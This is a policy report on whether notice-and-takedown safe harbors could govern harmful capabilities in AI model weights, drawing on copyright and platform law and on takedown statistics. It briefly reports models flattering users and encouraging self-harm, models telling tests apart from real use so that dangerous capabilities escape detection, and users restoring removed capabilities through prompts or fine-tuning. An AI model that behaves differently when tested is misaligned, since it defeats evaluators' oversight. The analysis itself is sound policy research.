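# Would notice-and-takedown safe harbors work for harmful capabilities in model weights?

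## What the proposal is and what it needs to work

Under notice and takedown, the recipient of a complaint about specific material must remove it or lose legal protection. Search engines and video sites operate under such rules, the best known of which is Section 512 of the US Copyright Act. If a film studio notifies a video site of a pirated copy and the site deletes it, the studio cannot collect damages from the site for having hosted it. Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" for a rule that protects a party from liability as long as it meets stated conditions.

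A similar bargain might suit companies that develop AI models. Suppose an outsider discovers, months after a model's release, that it gives real help with building a weapon or attacking computer systems. The company did not intend this and may not have known. Under a safe harbor, the company would owe nothing for earlier harm if it fixed the model promptly. Developers mostly lack a reason to welcome reports of such problems now, and the safe harbor would give them one. Much of the doubt about the bargain arises because a capability is not stored in a model as a separate file that the company can delete.

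### Weights, hosting and capabilities

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of many connected simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Each weight gives the strength of one connection between units, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Shorter rounds of training then prepare the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds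 of millions of dollars, so a developer cannot do it again in response to each complaint.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it through an app or programming interface without receiving the weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some companies let customers do extra training on a hosted model without giving them the weights.

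A harmful capability is a model's ability to give real help with a seriously harmful task, such as building a weapon or attacking computer systems, beyond what people could get without the model. Researchers can measure this with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with an alternative, such as only the ordinary internet. If the people using the model do no better, the model may not add to the danger, even if it can produce fluent text about weapons.

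A capability has no address, unlike a pirated film on a server, which is the same every time someone plays it and can be deleted without affecting anything else. The capability may not come from any objectionable training material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing high-school chemistry from a model for that reason would probably go too far. The danger also depends on who is asking. A user who already has a recipe may need the model only to explain one obscure step, and the same explanation could be harmless if given to anyone else.

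### An objection from 2023

The comparison between taking down a file and changing a model dates from 2023, when computer scientists and lawyers held the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law. Their report, published later that year, has a section headed "Notice and Takedown ≠ Machine Unlearning". Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain knowledge or skills.

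Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that training disperses the effect of each example throughout the model, where it is hard to trace. To remove one example, a developer would have to find and cancel its effect everywhere, or else retrain the whole model. They added that neither "impact" nor "removal" had a good definition, so it was unclear what would count as success.

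Cooper and colleagues' account is dated and should not settle the matter now. They were describing the methods of 2023, which they called very young and mostly too expensive to run on deployed systems. They were also concerned mainly with copyright and privacy, so they asked how to remove a training example, such as a novel or somebody's personal records.

Targeting a capability instead of specific examples is harder in one way, because there may be no offending example to look for. It is easier in another, because someone worried about nerve agents cares only whether anybody can get that help from the model, whereas a privacy regulator may insist that a person's data leave no trace in the weights. Bogen and colleagues, who include many of the workshop's participants and some of the people who first wrote the "≠", separate the two aims. Removal takes the influence of data or knowledge out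 of the weights, while suppression only makes certain outputs less likely. They suspect that people often want suppression. They doubt that either will ever deliver full legal compliance, but suggest that courts and regulators could ask whether a developer took reasonable steps and spare it massive fines if it had, which would be close to a safe harbor.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, had meanwhile sketched a notice rule for libel that left the weights alone. The Technology Policy Institute released *Large Libel Models* (2023), a podcast interview with him, two days before the workshop opened. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he discusses a man, "R.R.", about whom an AI program had invented quotations and a federal prosecution. Volokh argues that once R.R. alerts the company, it should add the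 false claims to a table and have a filter check every answer against that table before a user sees it. If the company fails to do this fairly promptly, he argues, it is knowingly or recklessly spreading a falsehood. He concedes that the filter would block some innocent mentions of R.R. and miss some rewordings of the false claims.

He was not much worried about people who trick filters, and for libel he was probably right, because most people who look up R.R. want the truth about him and have no reason to make the model repeat a known falsehood. This reasoning fails for dangerous capabilities, because the people it is most important to stop will work hardest to get around the filter.

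### Liability and its exceptions

What a safe harbor is worth to a developer depends on what the developer would otherwise owe.

*Strict Liability* (Wagner 2012) defines strict liability as liability for injury or damage without fault, meaning without intention or negligence. The usual example is a manufacturer that must pay when its defective product hurts someone, even if it took precautions.

Negligence, by contrast, is a failure to meet a certain standard of care, according to RVCC's college textbook *Introduction to Tort Law*. A developer that tested its model as carefully as the standard requires would owe nothing, even if harm followed. The standard for AI is unsettled, and Cooper and colleagues expected it to keep changing as the technology changes.

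A safe harbor is an exception to either strict liability or negligence. If a developer meets the listed conditions, the court does not consider whether the product was defective or the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the exception protects careful developers who would otherwise have to pay damages. Under negligence, careful developers already have a defense and gain mostly certainty, so careless developers benefit more.

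"Safe harbor" has another meaning in AI policy. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) call for a safe harbor for outside researchers who test models in good faith. That would protect the person who finds a problem, while the safe harbor discussed here protects the company that made the model. The two could work together, since notice-and-takedown needs people who are free to look for problems to report.

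All this assumes that developers face some liability, and in many places it is unclear that they do. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents but creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. The European Union never adopted its proposed directive on AI liability, though it did revise its general rules on defective products. In the United States, it will not be easy to hold makers of general-purpose models liable, according to Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* A developer that expects to win in court anyway has little reason to make costly repairs in return for immunity.

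### The regime in five steps

In its plainest form the regime would run as follows.

1. Someone finds a harmful capability in a released model. The finder might be an academic, a security firm, a government institute or a rival company.
2. The finder sends the developer a notice describing the capability.
3. The developer fixes the model by a deadline. It may change the weights, add a filter around the model or restrict who can use it.
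4. Someone checks the fix.
5. If the fix holds, the law shields the developer from liability for harm that the capability did before the deadline.

In a hypothetical case, a university group discovers on March 1 that a hosted model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water plant, and the law allows thirty days for a fix. The developer changes the model on March 20, and a testing body approves the change a week later. Criminals had already used the model to attack one plant in February and another in mid-March. Neither plant can recover anything from the developer, though both could have sued under whatever liability rule applied if the developer had missed the deadline. The safe harbor would not cover an attack in May, whether or not the developer had met the deadline.

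Checking that a capability has been removed from a model has no real counterpart in platform law, because anyone can click on a link and see that a video is gone. A developer's claim to have removed a capability is weak evidence until someone has tried hard to restore it and failed.

A related design relies less on outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors that can reduce penalties or grant immunity for organizations that discover their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These safe harbors exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases, which would matter a good deal here because helping to build a weapon is among the most serious.

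### Four conditions

A notice-and-takedown regime for model weights depends on four conditions: the notice can identify its target, the fix works, the fix reaches every copy, and little harm is done before the notice. These conditions are tested in later sections, and the answers may differ for hosted and open-weight models.

Identifying the target of a notice is easy when the target is a file. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* argues that notice and takedown was designed for discrete, stable files and fits poorly with material that a model produces afresh for each user. For false statements about people, a workable substitute is to have the complainant identify the exact prompt and output, as a proposal in the James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* would. For a capability, one prompt is too narrow a target, because different wording may produce the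 same help, and "chemistry" is far too broad. A useful notice has to describe something between the two, precisely enough that the developer knows what to change and the tester knows what to try.

The fix must then hold up when people rephrase the request quoted in the notice, and it must leave legitimate related work intact. Even if the fix removes knowledge from the model, users can restore it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that users can get around limits on a model's capabilities by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through further training.

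Whether a fix reaches every copy depends almost entirely on how the developer released the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but the people who most want the dangerous ability have the least reason to install it.

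The remaining condition, that little harm comes before the notice, gets less attention than it should. A safe harbor that covers all harm up to the deadline is tolerable when the typical loss is a week of unpaid film viewing, but much harder to defend if one early misuse could kill a large number of people. Nothing guarantees that a well-meaning tester will find the capability before a criminal does. Testing before release is also less reassuring than it used to be, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

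Developers train their models themselves, and they sometimes suspect a harmful capability before anyone complains. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A video site, by contrast, can usually say that a stranger uploaded the file and that it knew nothing about the problem until it received a complaint.

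## What platform safe harbor laws require

Congress wrote section 512 for companies in the video site's position. It was part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which was a compromise between copyright owners and internet companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Copyright owners expected easy digital copying to bring massive piracy, while internet companies worried that uncertainty about their liability would stifle new services.

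### How section 512 works

Section 512 of U.S. copyright law (Title 17 of the U.S. Code) contains four safe harbors for carrying data across a network, keeping temporary copies, hosting what users upload, and linking to other sites. A company that does several of these must qualify for each safe harbor separately. "Notice and takedown" usually refers to the rule for hosts.

Before any complaint arrives, a host must appoint an agent to receive complaints and give the agent's contact details to the public and the Copyright Office. It must also adopt, announce and reasonably carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and it must not interfere with the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works. A host loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

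The copyright owner starts the procedure with a signed, written notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the material that infringes it, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that he has authority to act for the owner. The perjury penalty covers only the claim of authority, so a sender who is careless about whether a video infringes does not risk prosecution. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes is liable for the damage this causes.

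The notice must also contain enough information for the host to locate the material, in practice usually a web address. A studio cannot simply write that its film is somewhere on the site. If a notice falls well short of these requirements, a court may not count it as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and includes the sender's contact details, the host must promptly try to help the sender fix the rest, or the defective notice can count against the host.

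After a valid notice, the host must remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously". Congress did not specify a number of days. In return, the host owes the copyright owner no damages, costs or attorneys' fees for having stored the material. A court can still issue an injunction, but only a narrow one, such as an order to block particular material or close a particular account.

The host must promptly tell the user who uploaded the material that it has been removed. The user can then send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has sued the user by then. If the counter-notice arrives on Monday, March 2, the video returns between March 16 and March 20. If the host follows this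 procedure, the user cannot sue it for the removal and the copyright owner cannot sue it for the restoration.

This part would work poorly for dangerous capabilities. Few people would accept a rule that restored a disputed weapons capability by default after two weeks. It is also unclear who would send the counter-notice, since the people harmed by an overbroad fix are legitimate users who didn't upload anything.

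Section 512(d) sets a similar rule for search engines. The notice identifies a link instead of a file, and the search engine removes the link. The duty to restore material after a counter-notice covers only what a host stores for its subscribers, so the owner of a delisted page has no equivalent right to have the link restored. The page stays online but is harder to find, so delisting is closer to suppression than to removal.

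Neither hosts nor search engines have a "stay-down" duty to keep removed material from coming back. If another user uploads the same film an hour later, the studio must send another notice. Under Section 512(m), companies do not have to monitor their services or look for infringement to keep their protection. The only safe harbor condition that deals with recurrence is the repeat-infringer policy, which works by closing accounts.

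### Knowledge without a notice

Even without a notice, a host can lose protection if it does not act expeditiously once it has actual knowledge of infringement or is aware of facts from which infringement is "apparent". Lawyers call the latter "red flag" knowledge. These rules are in tension with section 512(m), which does not require a company to look for infringement, because the company may still be liable for what it sees.

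The leading case on this is *Viacom v. YouTube*. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in 2007 for more than $1 billion, in a case that eventually covered about 79,000 clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of its streams contained copyrighted material. Viacom argued that, given these estimates, YouTube could hardly claim it didn't know about the infringement.

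In 2012, the federal appeals court in New York decided that the estimates were not enough by themselves. Knowledge removes a host's protection only if it is knowledge of specific and identifiable infringements, because a host that knows only that piracy is common does not know what to delete. The court applied the same requirement to red flags. Actual knowledge depends on what the host really believed, while a red flag depends on whether the specific infringement would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the same facts.

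The judges also held that willful blindness can count as knowledge. People are willfully blind if they know something is very likely true and deliberately avoid confirming it. YouTube could therefore decline to search its site, but it could not deliberately avoid checking a particular clip it strongly suspected was infringing. The appeals court sent the case back, and in 2013 the trial judge again ruled for YouTube because Viacom could not show that YouTube knew of the particular clips in the lawsuit. The companies settled in 2014.

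An AI developer's protection could depend on the line between general and specific knowledge. In 2025, several companies had inconclusive results when they tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. The copyright cases don't settle whether such results would be general awareness, like YouTube's estimates, or a red flag about one identifiable capability. Developers could keep their protection if courts chose the first reading, but under the second, a developer that tested carefully could lose its protection while one that avoided testing kept it, unless the willful blindness rule applied to the one that avoided testing.

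### Three other designs

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is simpler. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, even after the service receives a complaint. The rule covers most civil claims over users' posts, including libel, but does not apply to intellectual property law, federal criminal law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims.

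*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) established that notice makes no difference to liability. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the dead, and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with them. He received many threatening calls and complained to AOL, which took down the first advertisement, but others appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable for posts it left up after learning of them.

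The federal appeals court in Virginia rejected this for reasons that apply to any notice regime. A service that faces liability after each complaint will tend to delete whatever people complain about, true or false, because deleting takes less work than investigating. It will also be reluctant to monitor its own site, because it would then have knowledge of whatever it found. The judges thought Congress had wanted to avoid both results. Under the ruling, somebody in Zeran's position has no claim against a service, even if it ignores him completely.

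The protection is less useful to a defendant that must go through a long lawsuit to invoke it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which involved claims that social media companies had designed their products to addict young people. Meta had lost part of its Section 230 argument before the trial judge and wanted to appeal immediately. The three judges dismissed the appeal because Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, according to the opinion's text on FindLaw. A party can ordinarily appeal only after final judgment, as the privacy group EPIC explains, and this kind of defense does not fall within the narrow exception. More than 3,000 federal lawsuits can now go forward, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

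The ruling did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims, but it made that question more expensive to litigate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that smaller services without Meta's money will have to fight cases that the law ultimately bars. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects some of them to take down lawful speech instead. Anyone drafting a safe harbor for AI developers would also have to decide whether it should let courts dismiss cases early. A safe harbor that depends on whether a fix worked would probably require evidence and expert witnesses, so it could not end many cases early.

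The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) is closer to section 512, but it covers every kind of illegal content. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for content it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal, or if it acts expeditiously once it knows. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor. Courts can order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement even when the host owes no damages.

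The EU law also requires every host to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content, and a notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. A notice establishes that the host knew of the illegal content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes content must give the affected user its reasons. Larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal, cooperate with outside dispute bodies, and suspend both users who frequently post plainly illegal content and people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. A host that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, even if it is not liable for any post.

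The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, is stricter and narrower than section 512. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, a limited stay-down duty that section 512 lacks. Platforms need not give the uploader a chance to reply, and they are not liable for removing lawful material in good faith.

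The Take It Down Act is not really a safe harbor, because a platform cannot opt out by giving up legal protection and defending itself in court. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from any covered platform that fails to comply.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Duty to prevent return | Appeal | Penalty for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512, hosts | Valid notice, or specific knowledge from elsewhere | "Expeditiously" | None for the file; close repeat infringers' accounts | Counter-notice; material returns in 10–14 business days unless the complainant sues | Loss of the shield; damages only if copyright law makes the host liable |
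| Section 512, search engines | The same, for a link | "Expeditiously" | None for the link | No counter-notice procedure | Same as for hosts |
| Section 230 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Digital Services Act | Notice of recognizable illegality, or other knowledge | "Expeditiously" | No general monitoring; suspend frequent offenders; obey specific court orders | Internal complaint, then outside dispute body (larger platforms) | Loss of the exemption; separate fines for procedural failures |
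| Take It Down Act | Valid request from the person depicted | 48 hours | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies | None | Federal Trade Commission action and civil penalties |

Platforms can meet a 48-hour deadline for an image because deleting it takes seconds and there is little to investigate. The identical-copies rule is also workable because software can detect copies of a known file. Measuring how often platforms remove too much or too little under such rules requires evidence of how the rules have been applied.

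### A shield for people who were not liable

Companies have a reason to meet Section 512's conditions only if they would otherwise have to pay damages. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court cast doubt on whether they would.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) concerned Cox, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each linking apparent piracy to a Cox subscriber's internet address.

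Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended service after further notices, and considered termination after thirteen. Cox said this ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The company could not use the safe harbor because a court had decided in an earlier case that Cox had not reasonably carried out its repeat-infringer policy.

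A jury found Cox liable for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The appeals court set aside the award and one of the two grounds for it, but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement by continuing to serve people it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court reversed that finding too, and all nine justices agreed on the result.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowledge that some customers will infringe is not enough, and neither is a failure to stop them. Lower courts had often asked whether a company knew of infringement and materially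 contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Tyler Ochoa, says the majority seems to have rejected that test.

Sony objected that this made the safe harbor pointless, because Congress would have had little reason to protect access providers that cut off repeat infringers if those providers were not liable anyway. Thomas replied that the 1998 act "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability. He cited section 512(l), under which a company that fails to qualify for the safe harbor keeps all its other defenses.

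Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's reasoning removed the incentive Congress had created. Under that rule, she wrote, an access provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. A provider that promoted infringement might still be liable, but the safe harbor would not help it, because it could hardly claim to be carrying out a reasonable policy against infringement.

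Thomas's reading of the text is hard to fault, but it does not address Sotomayor's point about incentives. The Congressional Research Service notes that the requirements are optional for providers that don't need the protection. It suggests that Congress could monitor whether these providers stop complying and, if necessary, make some of the requirements mandatory.

The effect on hosts is probably smaller. *Cox* involved the safe harbor for companies that carry data, which has no takedown procedure. A host can still be liable for its own copying, or "vicariously" liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could have supervised. Section 512 denies protection in some of those cases, but the *Viacom* court read that exclusion narrowly, so a host does not lose protection just because it can delete a video. Hosts can therefore still benefit from complying, though less than before.

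*Cox* is a copyright decision and does not govern a negligence claim by someone injured in an attack. But it shows that a safe harbor gives companies a reason to comply only if they could otherwise be liable, so the bills that would create liability for AI developers matter to this proposal. A law could instead impose a duty directly, with its own penalty, as the Take It Down Act does.

Sotomayor's own approach would not necessarily help the injured person. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, but only on proof that the provider intended to help the wrongdoer. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. But gun manufacturers who knew that some dealers sold illegally to Mexican cartels had escaped liability the year before, because their knowledge was too general.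 A developer notified that its model can guide an attack on a water plant gains the same sort of general knowledge, since it learns that misuse is possible but not who will attempt it.

### Whose material it is

These laws are all written for material that comes from someone other than the service. Section 512 protects storage "at the direction of a user", Section 230 applies to information from another provider, and the EU exemption covers what a host stores at a user's request. The Take It Down Act likewise applies mainly to services that carry what their users post.

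Safe harbor laws assume that someone other than the host supplied the material. This makes it plausible that the host didn't know about the material, and it gives the victim someone else to sue. Section 512 even lets a copyright owner obtain a subpoena to identify the alleged infringer, so the owner can pursue the uploader instead of the platform. Both justifications for the safe harbor are weaker if the company made the material itself.

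Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide whether they still hold for text that an AI system composes. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with its ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word for "scam" to a search for the German bookseller Verlagshaus24, and the overview for that search began by confirming the suspicion. It accused the company of luring customers into subscriptions and connected it with firms to which it had no link. Its cited source did not mention the company.

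The publishers behind the bookseller then notified Google. Their lawyer sent a complaint on February 2, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The publishers resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form. A search on February 10 still returned much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

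German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment. On May 28 the judges refused, and they prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. They reasoned that the overview was Google's own content because it answered the question in its own words and structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

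The court also reasoned that search engines had been protected because nobody could use the internet without them and they cannot investigate every page they list. Neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can compare a summary with its sources. The owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers harmed by those claims might have no one to sue.

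The judges thought one might consider a duty to check generated statements only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide, because Google had received complaints and still failed to check. They would not have limited such a duty to obvious violations. Google also argued that a machine-learning revision had since removed the text, but this did not persuade the court, because the system might produce something similar again. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that switching off one particular answer is not enough. Deleting a file would ordinarily satisfy a takedown notice under section 512, but the Munich court granted an injunction even though the text had disappeared.

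The Munich ruling is a preliminary decision by a court of first instance, and Google is appealing it, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Four days later, a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a search format in a trademark case about cheap imitations of perfumes. SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions are compatible because the overview in the Berlin case stayed close to the search results, unlike the one in the Munich case. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the German courts converging on liability for generated text, with related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

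American lawyers disagree about the same question under Section 230. The statute withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that description. Volokh, whose filter proposal for libel assumes that AI companies can be liable, takes this view, as do the two members of Congress who wrote the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though the court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

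There is a respectable argument that Section 230 does protect developers from liability for some model outputs. Courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A model that faithfully summarizes a web page, or rewrites a libel the user typed in, may have added nothing unlawful. The argument is weakest when the harmful part comes from the model, as when a user who knows no chemistry receives a working recipe for a nerve agent. The question is unsettled, but a developer would be unwise to rely on Section 230 in such a case.

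Developers also have defenses that do not depend on any safe harbor. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A developer that relies on not knowing has reason to dislike notices, because each one adds to what it knows and so weakens that defense. A safe harbor could remove this worry if the developer trusts its protection to hold.

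The platform premise fits a website such as Hugging Face, because other people train and upload the models it hosts, each file has an address, and the site can delete it. An ordinary notice-and-takedown rule could apply with little change, though deleting a file would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

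## What notice and takedown did to hosting and search

Notice and takedown began on a small scale. *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) counted 734 notices that Google had passed to a public archive between 2002 and 2005. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) reports 108 million removal requests to Google's search engine in six months of 2013 and 345 million in 2014. By 2025 the annual figure had passed five billion, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Google stopped updating its public counter in May 2026, when the running total was 17.9 billion. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar) found 3.4 billion more in the underlying data.

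Urban and Quilter's early figures are for notices, while the later totals are for links, and one notice can list many links. Microsoft's search engine Bing received 5.9 million requests in the first half of 2026, covering 254.7 million links, or about 43 per request. The growth is enormous even after allowing for this difference.

Most takedown notices come from software. Copyright owners hire firms whose programs search for pirated copies and send notices without anyone reading them. One such firm, Link-Busters, works for book publishers and reported 3.2 billion links to Google in 2025.

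AI has made notices even easier to send. Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com, received 838 unusable reports from a single monitoring company in the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes them as AI-generated complaints about material the company did not host. Automattic suspects that the senders earn money for each report, whether or not it is valid. A notice regime for AI models would probably start with few complaints, as section 512 did. But people can also automate the search for dangerous model outputs, so lawmakers should not assume that the number will stay small if they require developers to investigate each notice.

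### How many notices were sound

The most thorough evidence on the quality of notices comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which reports three studies. The first used confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. The second examined a random sample of the 108 million requests made over six months of 2013, nearly all of them to Google Web Search. The third covered a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search from the same six months. Law graduate students at Berkeley read the sampled requests and compared each complaint with the material it targeted.

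The Web Search sample contained 1,800 requests, all apparently automated. In 4.2 percent, the link didn't lead to the work the sender was complaining about, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Including less clear-cut problems, 28.9 percent of the requests were questionable. In about 15 percent, the sender may not have identified the work or the infringing material well enough. Often the link led to a page of search results that kept changing, so nobody could tell what the complaint was about. Another 7.3 percent targeted material with a reasonable claim to fair use, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism.

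The Image Search requests came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70 percent of them raised serious questions. One person had sent 53 percent of the requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the questionable share falls to roughly 36 percent, still higher than for the automated notices. The remaining senders often complained about something other than copyright or overlooked an obvious fair use argument.

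Defenders of copyright enforcement rightly reply that the quantitative results describe notices to one company, Google. Google also paid for part of the work, though Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on the methods and did not see the results before publication. They used Google's notices because no other service had disclosed so many over so long a period. With 1,800 requests chosen at random, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so 28.9 percent is a good estimate for Google Web Search in 2013, but it may not be for a photo site or a web host.

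It is hard to say in which direction the other services differ. Nearly all the sampled requests targeted file-sharing sites, where a mistaken removal rarely harms anyone's legitimate speech. Some services that still read their notices told the researchers that they rejected more than half. But a court might have upheld many of the claims labeled "questionable". Accuracy also varies widely by sender. TorrentFreak says Link-Busters has a good record because it targets a small group of sites, mostly pirate libraries. Other senders have reported Wikipedia entries and government websites.

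*The Failure of the DMCA Notice and Takedown System* (2013), by law professor Bruce Boyden, reports that the major film studios requested about 25 million removals in six months and received only eight counter-notices. Boyden reasoned that more people would have objected if many of the requests had been wrong.

Counter-notices are an unreliable measure of mistaken removals because they can understate or overstate them. The services that Urban and colleagues interviewed called the counter-notice procedure impractical, and neither sample contained any counter-notices, even to requests that were plainly wrong. People objected more often on YouTube, which tells uploaders about a removal and gives them a form. In the second half of 2023, 7.5 percent of removals through its public complaint form led to a counter-notice, but YouTube rejected about three-quarters of these as incomplete or unexplained.

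### Removing first and checking later

Section 512 gives hosts the incentive that the *Zeran* judges feared, to delete whatever people complain about. A host that keeps infringing material may owe damages for every work, but it normally owes nothing for removing lawful material. The jury's award against Cox, since overturned, was about $100,000 per work. A small legal team also cannot read millions of notices. Karaganis and Urban concluded that the safest course was to remove everything complained of, and some companies did.

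Google removed 97.5 percent of the links it was asked to remove, a low rate among companies that get large numbers of automated notices. If that rate held during the six-month study, Google delisted about 1.8 million links that did not match the work in the complaint, even if every refusal caught a mistaken request. Bing accepted 99.71 percent in the first half of 2026, excluding requests that failed a preliminary check, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*.

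People who want to hide something have learned to exploit notice and takedown. In June 2026, the British trade magazine Press Gazette published an article about Clickout Media, a marketing company that had bought three sports news websites and filled them with error-filled stories by invented AI reporters. Within about a week, the article had disappeared from Google's results after an entity called DRF Corp sent Google a notice accusing the magazine of copying its "entire content word for word". The supposed original was a month-old Reddit post about online casinos, and anyone who opened both pages would have seen that they had nothing in common (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*).

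Google restored the article after a few days, but it had never told the magazine about the removal. Press Gazette heard from search specialists who were following the story. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that DRF Corp had filed more than 10,000 requests. Google has said that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That is probably true, since a few large firms send most of the links, but it does little to help a publisher whose article is removed because of an unknown sender. Helsinki Times (2026) reports that fake notices kept some of its articles out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue.

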